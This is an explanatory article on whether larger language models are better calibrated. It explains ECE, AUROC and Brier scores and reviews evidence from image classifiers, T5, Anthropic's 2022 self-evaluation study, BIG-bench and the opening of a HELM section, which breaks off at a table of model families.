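# Are larger language models better calibrated? Tests across model families

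## What calibration is and why model size might matter

In machine learning, calibration is how closely a model's confidence in its answers matches how often they are right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. The same applies to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. If it answers 500 questions with a confidence of 0.8, about 400 of the answers should be right. A confidence of 0.95 helps people decide which answers to check only if about one in twenty such answers is wrong.

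Developers measure the size of a language model in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Larger models usually answer more questions correctly, but their confidence isn't necessarily more trustworthy, because a model can become more accurate and more overconfident at the same time. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) reported that Anthropic's larger language models were better calibrated than its smaller ones. That may not hold for models that other developers built differently, and testing it requires careful measurement.

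### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer being correct. The model can write this out as a number or phrase, or researchers can read it from the probabilities the model computes, at every step, for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can look up the probabilities of the options, rescale them to add up to one, and take the highest as the model's confidence in its answer.

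Write $\hat p$ for the confidence in an answer, and let $c$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model is perfectly calibrated if

$$P(c = 1 \mid \hat p = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Nobody can check this condition directly, because on a finite test very few answers share exactly the same confidence. Researchers therefore sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and compare, bin by bin, the average confidence with the share of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

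$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, $n_m$ is the number in bin $B_m$, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. A lower ECE is better. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 80 right, then gives another 100 with a confidence of 0.6 and gets 60 right. The first bin has a gap of 0.1 and the second has none, so the ECE is ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0 = 0.05. This model is overconfident, but an underconfident one could get the same score because the absolute value discards the direction of the error.

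A second model could also get 140 of the 200 questions right but give every answer a confidence of 0.7, its average accuracy. All its answers fall into one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, so its ECE is zero. Yet its confidence is useless for picking out the 60 wrong answers. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) gives a sharper example, in which a model is right half the time. A constant confidence of 0.5 gets an ECE of 0, and so does a perfect oracle that gives 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one. A method that gives 0.75 to every right answer and 0.25 to every wrong one also separates the two groups perfectly, but its ECE is 0.25.

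What the constant model lacks is discrimination: how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(\hat p_{\text{right}} > \hat p_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac12\, P(\hat p_{\text{right}} = \hat p_{\text{wrong}})$$

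An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The first model above scores about 0.62 and the constant model exactly 0.5. Improving calibration can worsen discrimination. Histogram binning, for example, replaces each confidence with the measured accuracy of its bin. It had the best ECE overall among the methods tested in *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024), but it lowered AUROC in most cases because it leaves only about ten distinct confidence values to rank answers by.

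The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and again lower is better:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat p_i - c_i)^2$$

When all answers in a bin share one confidence, as in the example, the score splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\bigl(\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr)^2 + \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigl(1-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr)$$

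The first sum measures miscalibration. The second shrinks as each bin comes to hold mostly right or mostly wrong answers. The first model's Brier score is 0.005 + 0.2 = 0.205, and the constant model's is 0 + 0.21 = 0.21. The first model is therefore slightly better by Brier score but worse by ECE. For this reason, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) report all three measures together in *CALIBER*.

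The Brier score has its own drawback for comparing models of different sizes, because a model that is right more often tends to get a lower (better) score even if its calibration is no better. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found that Brier scores and error rates were highly correlated across image classifiers, and they had to subtract the part of the score that accuracy predicts to see the remaining differences.

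### Why published ECEs are hard to compare

The formula for ECE doesn't specify how to draw the bins. Equal-width bins divide the scale from 0 to 1 into equal intervals, while equal-count bins each hold the same number of answers, and the two can give very different scores. For example, a model might give 50 answers at confidence 0.91, all right, and 50 at 0.99, of which 45 are right. With ten equal-width bins, all 100 answers fall between 0.9 and 1.0, where the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.95, so the ECE is zero. Two equal-count bins separate the groups and give an ECE of 0.09. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) describe this kind of cancellation in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, and point out that neural networks tend to be so confident that one or two equal-width bins can contribute most of the score. They also ranked ten networks of the same architecture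 by many variants of the calibration error. The average correlations between the rankings were between 0.43 and 0.62 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and between 0.11 and 0.35 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

The number of bins also affects ECE. With many bins, each one holds few answers, so its measured accuracy can differ from the true value by chance. ECE counts a deviation in either direction as error, so these chance differences inflate it. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found that the bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models, and that equal-count bins come closer to the true error. Minderer and colleagues showed that the inflation is smaller for more accurate models. In one family of image classifiers, after a simple correction for general over- or underconfidence, ECE changed almost linearly with error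 rate, but whether it rose or fell depended on the number of bins. Larger models are usually more accurate, so the number of bins could also determine whether ECE rises or falls with size.

ECE also depends on which probabilities are counted. Some researchers count only the model's top answer, while others count every option. Suppose a model taking a four-option test gives its top answer a probability of 0.97 and each other option 0.01, and its top answer is right 80% of the time. If only top answers count, its ECE is 0.17. Counting every option halves the same model's ECE to 0.085, because three quarters of the entries are then options at 0.01, which are right about 6.7% of the time.

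The main studies differ in how they bin predictions and which answers they include. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used 15 equal-width bins and only top answers. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, used equal-width bins over all candidate answers. Kadavath and colleagues computed ECE from top answers in ten equal-count bins, though their calibration charts plot every option. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large benchmark study, also used ten equal-count bins. ECE values from different studies are therefore not directly comparable. Comparing models within a single study is safer, though binning still biases the estimates.

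### Families, tuning and temperature

A model family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer built in largely the same way. Comparing models within a family is usually the closest outsiders can get to changing size alone, because models from different families also differ in training text, architecture and much else.

A base model is a model trained only to predict text. There is reason to expect it to be reasonably calibrated, at least for the next token, because training penalises it by $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If a certain word follows a certain passage 30% of the time, the average penalty is smallest when the model gives that word a probability of 0.3, which is also the calibrated probability. Minderer and colleagues note that such penalties guarantee perfect calibration only at their minimum and with unlimited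 data. A larger model can get nearer to that minimum on its training text, which is the simplest argument that size should help. But this argument is about predicting the next token in ordinary text, which is different from predicting whether an answer to an exam question is correct.

Most models that the public uses have had further training. Instruction tuning trains a model on examples of instructions and good responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards responses that people prefer. A tuned model, meaning one that has been through either process or something similar, is no longer shaped by the original penalty alone, and a reward for preferred responses does not particularly encourage it to keep its probabilities in line with frequencies. Comparing a small base model with a large tuned one therefore cannot show whether size or tuning changed the calibration.

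Temperature is a number that flattens or sharpens a model's probabilities without changing their order. Each probability $p_k$ becomes

$$p_k' = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At $T = 2$, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25. At $T = 0.5$, they become about 0.99 and 0.01. The most probable answer stays the same, so accuracy does not change, but ECE can change a lot. Researchers often fit $T$ on held-out questions, a procedure known as temperature scaling. This shows how much of a model's miscalibration is uniform overconfidence or underconfidence, which a single number can correct.

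### Conflicting expectations before 2022

Before 2022, the best-known evidence on size came from image recognition, and it suggested that larger models were worse calibrated. Guo and colleagues trained ResNets, a type of neural network, on CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes, using 45,000 training images. They first varied the number of layers with 64 filters in each, then varied the number of filters per layer in 14-layer networks. As the networks grew in either way, classification error tended to fall, but ECE rose substantially.

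Their most striking comparison is between LeNet, an older 5-layer network, and a 110-layer ResNet. The ResNet had a lower error rate (27.8% against 44.9%) but a higher ECE (0.165 against 0.049). The two networks differ in design as well as size, so the controlled sweeps are better evidence. Guo and colleagues suggested that once a network classifies almost every training image correctly, it can still lower the training penalty by raising its confidence in those answers, and that a network with more capacity can take this further. The extra confidence is unwarranted on new images. They did not claim to have proved that capacity is the cause, and they found that other features of modern training, such as weaker regularisation (fewer constraints on how closely a network fits its training data), had a similar effect.

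Temperature scaling reduced the ResNet's ECE to 0.013 and LeNet's to 0.020, making the larger network the better calibrated of the two. Nearly all the miscalibration was general overconfidence, which a single fitted number could correct.

Three years later, Jiang and colleagues found the opposite trend in question answering. They tested T5, a Google model that learns by filling in missing stretches of text, and UnifiedQA, a version of T5 trained further on question-answering datasets. They used both models at 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. The prompt contained the question and its lettered options. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave to the full text of each option, rescaled so that the probabilities added up to one. The table shows their results averaged over several multiple-choice datasets and on one much harder test.

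| Model | Parameters | Accuracy, average | ECE, average | Accuracy, hard test | ECE, hard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 3 billion | 0.313 | 0.231 | 0.268 | 0.248 |
| T5 | 11 billion | 0.359 | 0.206 | 0.274 | 0.235 |
| UnifiedQA | 3 billion | 0.769 | 0.095 | 0.437 | 0.222 |
| UnifiedQA | 11 billion | 0.816 | 0.067 | 0.479 | 0.175 |

ECE fell with size in all four comparisons, but not under every correction. After additional training to improve calibration, followed by temperature scaling, the 11-billion-parameter UnifiedQA had a higher ECE on the hard test than the smaller model, 0.098 against 0.075.

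Jiang and colleagues knew that their result contradicted the one from images, and they offered an explanation. A ResNet soon exhausts a small dataset like CIFAR-100, but language models have so much text available that data is not the bottleneck, and a larger model uses its capacity to represent that text better and store more facts. This fits well with the mechanism Guo and colleagues described, since a model that has not exhausted its training data can still lower its penalty by predicting better. However, the explanation remains a conjecture because the experiment did not vary the amount of data. Minderer and colleagues did vary it for image classifiers, and found that increasing the data in the first stage of training from 1.3 million to 300 million images had no consistent effect on calibration. The evidence from T5 is also narrow, because it covers only two sizes of one lineage, and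 the larger model was also more accurate, which can lower ECE by itself.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that recent image classifiers tend to be underconfident, the opposite of what Guo and colleagues had found in older ones. One recent model, ConvNeXt, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while the older Vision Transformer had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 0.038. The more accurate model was again worse calibrated, but this time it was underconfident, so larger or better networks are not always overconfident.

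Jiang and colleagues also compared two models from other families, and the larger one was worse calibrated. They gave BART (0.4 billion parameters) and GPT-2 large (0.7 billion) the same question-answering training as UnifiedQA. Averaged across multiple-choice datasets, BART had an ECE of 0.166 and GPT-2 large had an ECE of 0.243. GPT-2 large was also far less accurate (0.414 against 0.662), so the difference in ECE may owe more to how well each design suits the task than to anything about confidence.

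Minderer and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger study of 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Within most families, larger models had higher ECE after temperature scaling. Size explained much less of the difference between families. At any given accuracy, Vision Transformers were better calibrated than models from the BiT family, and changing a BiT model's size did not close the gap.

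A test across model families therefore needs to check whether ECE falls with size within each of several families, when every model answers the same questions in the same format and is scored with the same formula. It also needs to check whether size predicts calibration between families, since the first can be true without the second. Suppose one developer's models go from an ECE of 0.04 at 1 billion parameters to 0.02 at 10 billion, and another's go from 0.10 at 10 billion to 0.08 at 100 billion. ECE falls with size in both families, but the smallest of the four models is better calibrated than the largest.

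## Anthropic's 2022 study and BIG-bench: a size trend on shared tasks

The best-known evidence that larger language models are better calibrated comes from a July 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues. They compared four Anthropic models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. Anthropic had trained all four the same way, each on 850 billion tokens of text, about 10% of it code. The study left out smaller models, which did badly on many of the tests. Most of the experiments used base models, so differences in later training cannot explain the trend with size.

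The multiple-choice questions came from five sources. Several hundred researchers wrote BIG-bench's 204 tasks to test language models, and the study used all the multiple-choice ones. MMLU has about 14,000 exam questions in 57 subjects. TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions, QuALITY tests comprehension of long passages, and LogiQA tests logical reasoning.

### The trend with size

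The main results use a lettered format, in which the prompt shows all the options and the model has only to give the letter of one. With a different question from the paper's own, the prompt looks like this:

```
Question: Which planet is closest to the Sun?
Choices:
(A) Venus
(B) Mercury
(C) Mars
Answer:
```

The researchers recorded the probability of each label, such as "(B)", and computed ECE from the top answers. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher, had reported promising calibration results on MMLU, which led them to start experimenting with answer formats.

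On BIG-bench, ECE fell as the models grew, and the 52-billion-parameter model's confidence came close to its accuracy across most of the range. Another score, which squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them and so gives large gaps more weight, showed much the same trend. Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration improved with size in almost all cases. The large models were well calibrated even on LogiQA, where their accuracy was low, and on TruthfulQA, which was designed to trip up language models. The paper plots the ECEs as curves without listing their values, so the direction of the trend is much easier to compare with other studies than its steepness.

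Calibration also depended on the number of solved examples in the prompt. On BIG-bench, it was usually good when the prompt contained only the question (zero-shot), and it improved when five examples came before the question (few-shot). The examples came at random from the test itself, and for BIG-bench from the same subtask as the question, so they showed the model what typical answers to that kind of question look like. It would therefore be unfair to compare a small model given five examples with a large one given none.

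The larger models were also more accurate, so their better calibration may simply be a by-product of accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues plotted ECE against accuracy for every BIG-bench task, after rescaling accuracy so that guessing counted as zero, and found no noticeable correlation. This is some evidence that a model can be well calibrated on tasks it does badly. But accuracy could still explain the trend across model sizes even if it does not predict which tasks a given model is well calibrated on. Some BIG-bench tasks also have few questions, and chance inflates ECE in small samples, which would tend to hide a real correlation.

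### Letters against full answers

BIG-bench's default prompt also lists the options, but without letters:

```
Question: Which planet is closest to the Sun?
choice: Venus
choice: Mercury
choice: Mars
Answer:
```

In this format, the model has to reproduce the text of its answer. Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration was poorer than when the model answered with a letter. They expected this because a letter is a single token, while an answer may have many. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so an option of five tokens with a probability of 0.9 each gets only 0.59. A long option can therefore get a lower probability than a short one because of its length, regardless of which is correct.

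They expected even worse results if the model could not see the options, because it might then word the same answer in several ways. Suppose a model answers Mercury 60% of the time and Venus 40%. If it always writes "Venus" but splits the 60% evenly among "Mercury", "the planet Mercury" and "it is Mercury", the exact text "Mercury" has a probability of only 0.2. Rescaling the two options' probabilities to sum to 1 gives Venus 0.67 and Mercury 0.33, even though the model answers Mercury more often. HELM later compared formats of this kind directly.

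Jiang and colleagues had found a size trend in T5 by scoring the full text of each option, so a size trend can appear without the lettered format. But the format does affect how well calibrated a model of any given size appears. If one developer reports results with letters and another with full answers, the difference between their results is weak evidence of a difference between their models.

### "None of the above"

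A model can answer a multiple-choice question just by comparing the options. To test whether the models could also recognise when all the listed answers were wrong, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of each question with "none of the above". This doesn't work for every question, but they judged that it made sense for the vast majority in MMLU, where the new option (D) is correct whenever the original (D) was.

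Accuracy on MMLU fell a lot, and the probabilities for option (D) became much less reliable. Even the 52-billion-parameter model gave the new option too little probability. Adding five or twenty worked examples that used the option did not solve the problem. The good calibration in the main results therefore depends on the right answer being on the list.

Later models still have this problem. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 28 models with between 1.5 billion and 671 billion parameters on MMLU questions where "none of the above" could suitably replace the right answer. Making that replacement lowered scores by 30–50% whatever the model's size. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 90.8% to 65.7%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 90.1% to 60.3%. Replacing a wrong option instead did little harm, so the phrase itself did not cause the drop. They measured confidence only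 for GPT-4o mini, and the probability it gave its chosen option fell by only 0.03 on average. If its accuracy fell about as much as the other models' did, it became substantially overconfident.

Results from late 2026 vary much more by task. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) covers recent decision models, which choose from a supplied list. When the other choices were random and unrelated to the question, the models picked "none of the above" 93–100% of the time. When the other choices were plausible but wrong answers about cases from the European Court of Human Rights, they picked it only 7–37% of the time. When that option was removed from the legal lists, every remaining choice was wrong, but two of the models, Jev and Liquid d1, still had mean confidences of 0.83 and 0.87, respectively, in their answers.

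### P(True): judging a proposed answer

Because the models handled "none of the above" so badly, Kadavath and colleagues tried asking about one answer at a time:

```
Question: Which planet is closest to the Sun?
Proposed Answer: Mercury
Is the proposed answer:
(A) True
(B) False
The proposed answer is:
```

P(True) is the probability the model gives to "(A)". The study first tested P(True) on answers from BIG-bench, pairing each right answer with one randomly chosen wrong one. ECE again fell as models got larger. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

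This format also works for questions without options. The researchers had each model answer trivia questions (TriviaQA), fill in the missing last words of passages (LAMBADA), and solve arithmetic problems, school mathematics problems (GSM8k) and short programming tasks (HumanEval). They then asked the same model for the P(True) of each answer. Judging these answers was harder than judging the ones in BIG-bench, because the model had already given its own wrong answers a fair amount of probability when writing them.

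P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5 without worked examples, but reasonably well calibrated with twenty. The examples helped calibration more than discrimination (measured by AUROC). Discrimination improved when the prompt also included several of the model's other answers to the same question, particularly where the answers were short.

Self-evaluation improved with size in almost all cases. As the models grew, the gap widened between the accuracy of answers with a P(True) above 0.5 and the accuracy of all answers. The researchers also had models of each size judge answers from models of every other size. Larger models were better judges, and small models' answers were the easiest to judge, whichever model judged them. The large models therefore did better at self-evaluation even though their own answers were harder to judge, which is stronger evidence for an effect of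 size than the self-evaluation results alone.

Other ways of measuring confidence did not show the same trend. The researchers also measured how varied a model's answers to a question were, on the theory that varied answers indicate guessing. On HumanEval, as the models grew, this measure became worse at separating problems they could solve from those they could not. The larger models often wrote several different programs that all worked, so variety was no longer a sign of error.

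#### Why Brier scores on HumanEval did not fall

Although self-evaluation improved with size, Brier scores on HumanEval did not. The small models almost never wrote a working program, so a P(True) near zero for every answer was enough for an excellent score. If a share $a$ of the answers is right and every answer gets a confidence of exactly $a$, the Brier score is

$$a(1-a)^2 + (1-a)a^2 = a(1-a)$$

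For a model that solves 2% of the problems, this Brier score is about 0.02. Suppose a larger model solves 40% and assigns a 0.8 probability of being correct to every working program and 0.2 to every faulty one. Its Brier score is 0.04, twice as high, even though it separates working programs from faulty ones perfectly and the small model cannot separate them at all.

The expression $a(1-a)$ rises until accuracy $a$ reaches one half and then falls, so greater accuracy can worsen the Brier score on very hard tests, though it usually improves the score on easier ones. Kadavath and colleagues saw similarly unpromising trends on arithmetic and GSM8k for the same reason. They also warned that the small models' good calibration on these tests was trivial, because the models predicted failure almost every time.

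#### Does the trend in P(True) extend to other families?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) describes the P(True) result as a sudden change. It defines an ability as emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. It lists calibration by P(True) as emerging at 52 billion parameters, because P(True) gave better results than the probabilities of the answer options only in the largest model. But the comparison covered four models, so the evidence for a sudden change comes from just one of them. P(True) could also have overtaken the answer-option probabilities without a sudden change, if both improved steadily at different rates.

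More recent comparisons between families do not show a simple rise with size. *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) tested P(True) and related methods on five models, from Ministral-3-3B to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The table shows those two models' results with plain P(True) on TruthfulQA, MMLU and MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions.

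| Test | Accuracy, Ministral-3-3B | Accuracy, GPT-4.1 | AUROC, Ministral-3-3B | AUROC, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 36.5% | 65.0% | 0.572 | 0.708 |
| MMLU | 34.9% | 55.8% | 0.669 | 0.622 |
| MedMCQA | 20.2% | 42.2% | 0.652 | 0.639 |

GPT-4.1 was far more accurate on all three tests, but the small model's P(True) separated right from wrong answers slightly better on two of them. Kapikiran and colleagues measured this separation with AUROC, which they call "Calibration-AUC". AUROC measures discrimination, so the results cannot show which model's probabilities match its accuracy. The five models also come from different developers, which could hide a trend within each family.

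*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports that self-verification improved between Qwen models of 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, but that a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters was less reliable than its size would suggest. The study tested a small set of models, with only a few sizes per family, so the result shows little more than that reliability does not always increase with parameter count.

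### P(IK): predicting success before answering

P(True) applies to a particular answer. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. For each TriviaQA question, a model wrote 30 answers at a temperature of 1. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know", so the best prediction for that question would be 20/30, or about 0.67. The researchers added a small output layer to the model and trained the whole network to predict these labels. They also tried having the model write its confidence as a percentage, but saw no major gain in early experiments.

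P(IK) was very well calibrated on new TriviaQA questions in the larger models and less so in the smallest. When models trained only on trivia predicted their success at other tasks, discrimination generally improved with size and calibration tended to improve too, but even the 52-billion-parameter model was often badly calibrated. The table gives that model's scores after training on trivia alone and after training on the first four tasks listed. Neither training set included GSM8k.

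| Test | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, trivia only | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8k | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The arithmetic row shows that a model can discriminate well and still be poorly calibrated. After training on trivia alone, the model ranked arithmetic problems very well by how likely it was to solve them, but its Brier score was more than four times as high as after training on all four tasks. The model did worse on LAMBADA, where it gave nearly every passage a low P(IK). Its Brier score there was 0.431, well above the 0.25 it would have got by always predicting 0.5. Most of the miscalibration on unfamiliar tasks was underconfidence. On GSM8k, training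 on more tasks turned underconfidence into overconfidence, though calibration improved overall.

Two later papers report similar partial success. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) found some transfer across tasks and difficulty levels when a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model learned P(IK) from science questions alone. In *Confidence-Driven Multi-Scale Model Selection for Cost-Efficient Inference* (2026), a classifier trained on MMLU decided which questions an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model could handle. On GPQA, a much harder graduate-level set, it passed only 21 of 448 questions to that model, which answered 14 correctly. The classifier selected few questions but was still useful, although its yes-or-no decisions cannot show whether the underlying probabilities were calibrated.

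P(IK) did respond sensibly to some prompt changes it had not been trained on. For an obscure question about which state founded a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, the largest model's P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article containing the answer before the question. Hints for solving a math problem also raised P(IK), and correct hints did so more than incorrect ones.

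#### Self-knowledge or question difficulty?

A model could predict its own success fairly well just by learning which questions are hard for everyone. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, that had the same architecture but different training text. They looked at the TriviaQA questions that only one of the two answered correctly. On the 650 that only A got right, A's average P(IK) was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On the 826 that only B got right, A's was 0.408 and B's was 0.477. Each model was more confident on the questions only it got right, but only by about six percentage points, so most of what P(IK) measured was common to both models.

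In a further test, they trained each model to predict the other's successes. B predicted B's successes better than A did (AUROC 0.872 against 0.846), but the two models predicted A's successes equally well (both 0.863).

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, repeated this kind of experiment with larger models from different developers and found no such advantage. Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B were about equally good at predicting from the question alone whether Llama would answer it correctly, with accuracies of 77.6% and 78.2%. When they could also see the answer given, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models' answers. Qwen was also more accurate on MMLU itself, so it was more likely to have the right answer to compare with.

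The improvement in self-evaluation with size in Anthropic's models may come from larger models knowing more about the subject and having a better idea of which questions are hard, without any special access to their own state. The trend would still be real, but closely tied to accuracy.

### One temperature for an RLHF model

Kadavath and colleagues also ran what they called a quick experiment on models that Anthropic had trained further with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. Before any adjustment, these models seemed very badly calibrated. The researchers had expected this, because RLHF tends to concentrate a model's probability on the outputs that earn the most reward.

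A single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three different evaluations. In a question with two options, this temperature turns probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 into about 0.86 and 0.14. Since the same temperature worked on all three evaluations, most of the miscalibration must come from a general sharpening of the probabilities. RLHF had evidently left much of their useful information intact.

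That is encouraging, but it comes from one developer and one RLHF process. The researchers warned that more intensive training might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix, and later comparisons of base and tuned models test this more broadly. Comparing models by size is difficult in practice because a tuned model can look far worse calibrated than a base model until someone adjusts its temperature.

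### What BIG-bench found about its own models

Before Anthropic's study appeared, the BIG-bench collaboration had examined calibration on its tasks using models from more than one developer. According to Kadavath and colleagues, it analysed a wide range of models and showed that calibration improves with size. Norelli (2024), who led the team behind one of the tasks, gives a fuller account in *Artificial Scientific Discovery*, describing a project with 450 authors from 132 institutions.

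According to Norelli, BIG-bench tested OpenAI's GPT models alongside ordinary and sparse transformers, with sizes from millions to hundreds of billions of parameters. A sparse model uses only some of its parameters for each token. For his own task, Norelli lists four groups of models: OpenAI's GPT and Google's PaLM, BIG-G and BIG-G sparse. He reports that accuracy and calibration both improved with scale but remained poor in absolute terms. Performance was surprisingly similar across architectures, though the sparse models had some advantages.

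This is the first sign that the trend is not specific to Anthropic's recipe. But neither account breaks the calibration result down by model family, so neither shows whether ECE fell within each family or whether models of the same size from different developers were equally well calibrated. There is some reason to doubt that they were. Wei and colleagues describe a BIG-bench test of simple arithmetic in which accuracy rose sharply at 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 but only at 68 billion for Google's LaMDA. If the parameter count needed for the same skill can differ fivefold between families, the count needed for a given level of calibration may differ too.

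Norelli and Anthropic also disagree on how good calibration was. Norelli calls it poor even in large models, while Kadavath and colleagues describe their largest model as very well calibrated on the same collection. The answer format is a likely reason. Anthropic's models were less well calibrated in BIG-bench's default format, and *Scaling Language Models* explains that a BIG-bench multiple-choice task takes the text with the highest probability as the model's answer. The models also differed, so format may not account for the whole gap.

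#### Why the two results overlap

Anthropic's headline result uses BIG-bench's own questions, so anything odd about the questions affects both results, and they are not independent confirmations. If 5% of the questions in a test have the wrong answer marked as correct, a model that gives its answers a confidence of 0.98 and is actually right 98% of the time will score only about 93%. It will look overconfident by five points, and so will an equally good model from any other developer.

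Models from different developers also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered the MMLU questions in HELM. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the rate was 42%, against 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed.

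Kim and colleagues did not measure calibration. But if many models tend to give the same wrong answer, a question that one large model gets wrong with high confidence will probably produce the same error in others. Testing a second family on the same questions therefore adds less evidence than the number of answers suggests. It still adds some, because shared questions cannot by themselves make ECE fall with size in a family where it otherwise would not.

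Anthropic's results on MMLU, TruthfulQA, QuALITY and LogiQA partly address this, since they show that the trend does not depend on BIG-bench's questions. However, they come from the same four models, all from one family. BIG-bench covers several families, but with only one set of questions.

### Four sizes, one training run each

If chance alone decided the order of four models' ECEs, they would fall with every increase in size in one case out of 24. A steady decline on one test is therefore suggestive but not conclusive. Repeating it on further tests adds less evidence than independent results would, because a model that was unusually well calibrated by chance would probably do well on all of them.

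Training computation and the amount of text per parameter also varied with model size. Anthropic trained every model on the same 850 billion tokens, about 1,060 per parameter for the smallest and 16 for the largest. The largest model took roughly 65 times as much computation to train as the smallest. A developer who gave larger models proportionally more text, or trained small ones for longer, might get a different curve. The study can show that calibration improved as Anthropic scaled up its models in this way, but it cannot separate the effect of parameter count from that of computation.

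Kadavath and colleagues don't report training any model more than once with only the random starting values and the order of the training text changed. Models A and B come closest, but they had different training data, and the researchers used them to study P(IK). So there is no estimate of how much ECE would vary between two 12-billion-parameter models built in the same way.

The usual reason for training only one copy per size is cost. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced a family of open models for research on training and size, also trained one copy per size, and estimated that 25 copies of each would cost about $10 million in computing. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) later added nine more runs at each of the five smallest sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was mostly stable from run to run, except in two of the ten runs at 410 million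 parameters, where error had spiked suddenly during training.

Individual answers varied much more. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, two runs of the same size scored only about 0.5. Van der Wal and colleagues did not measure ECE, and their largest model was about half the size of Anthropic's smallest, so their results cannot provide the missing error bars. But if runs with nearly the same accuracy can give different answers to so many questions, their confidence in particular answers may differ too. A small difference in ECE between neighbouring sizes, such as 3 billion and 12 billion parameters, could then be due to random variation between runs.

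## HELM: 30 models from 12 organisations on the same tests

In 2022, developers rarely tested their language models on the same questions. The papers that introduced Google's T5 and Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model, for example, shared no test datasets. That November, Percy Liang and colleagues at Stanford University released *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), a benchmark that gave 30 models from 12 organisations the same questions and prompts. It measured calibration along with accuracy and five other properties. Earlier work had tested the average model on only 17.9% of HELM's 16 core tests, and HELM raised that to 96%.

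HELM can therefore show whether models from different developers are equally well calibrated. It is less useful for judging whether larger models are better calibrated, because the researchers plotted size only against accuracy.

### The models and the tests

The models range from 350 million to 530 billion parameters. They fall into 16 families, nine of which have only one member. The table lists the families in which HELM tested models of more than one known size.

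| Developer | Family | Parameters (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3 | 0.35, 1.3, 6.7, 175 |
| Cohere | Cohere | 0.41, 6.1, 13.1, 52.4 |
| AI21 Labs | J1 | 7.5, 17, 178 |
| Meta | OPT | 66, 175 |
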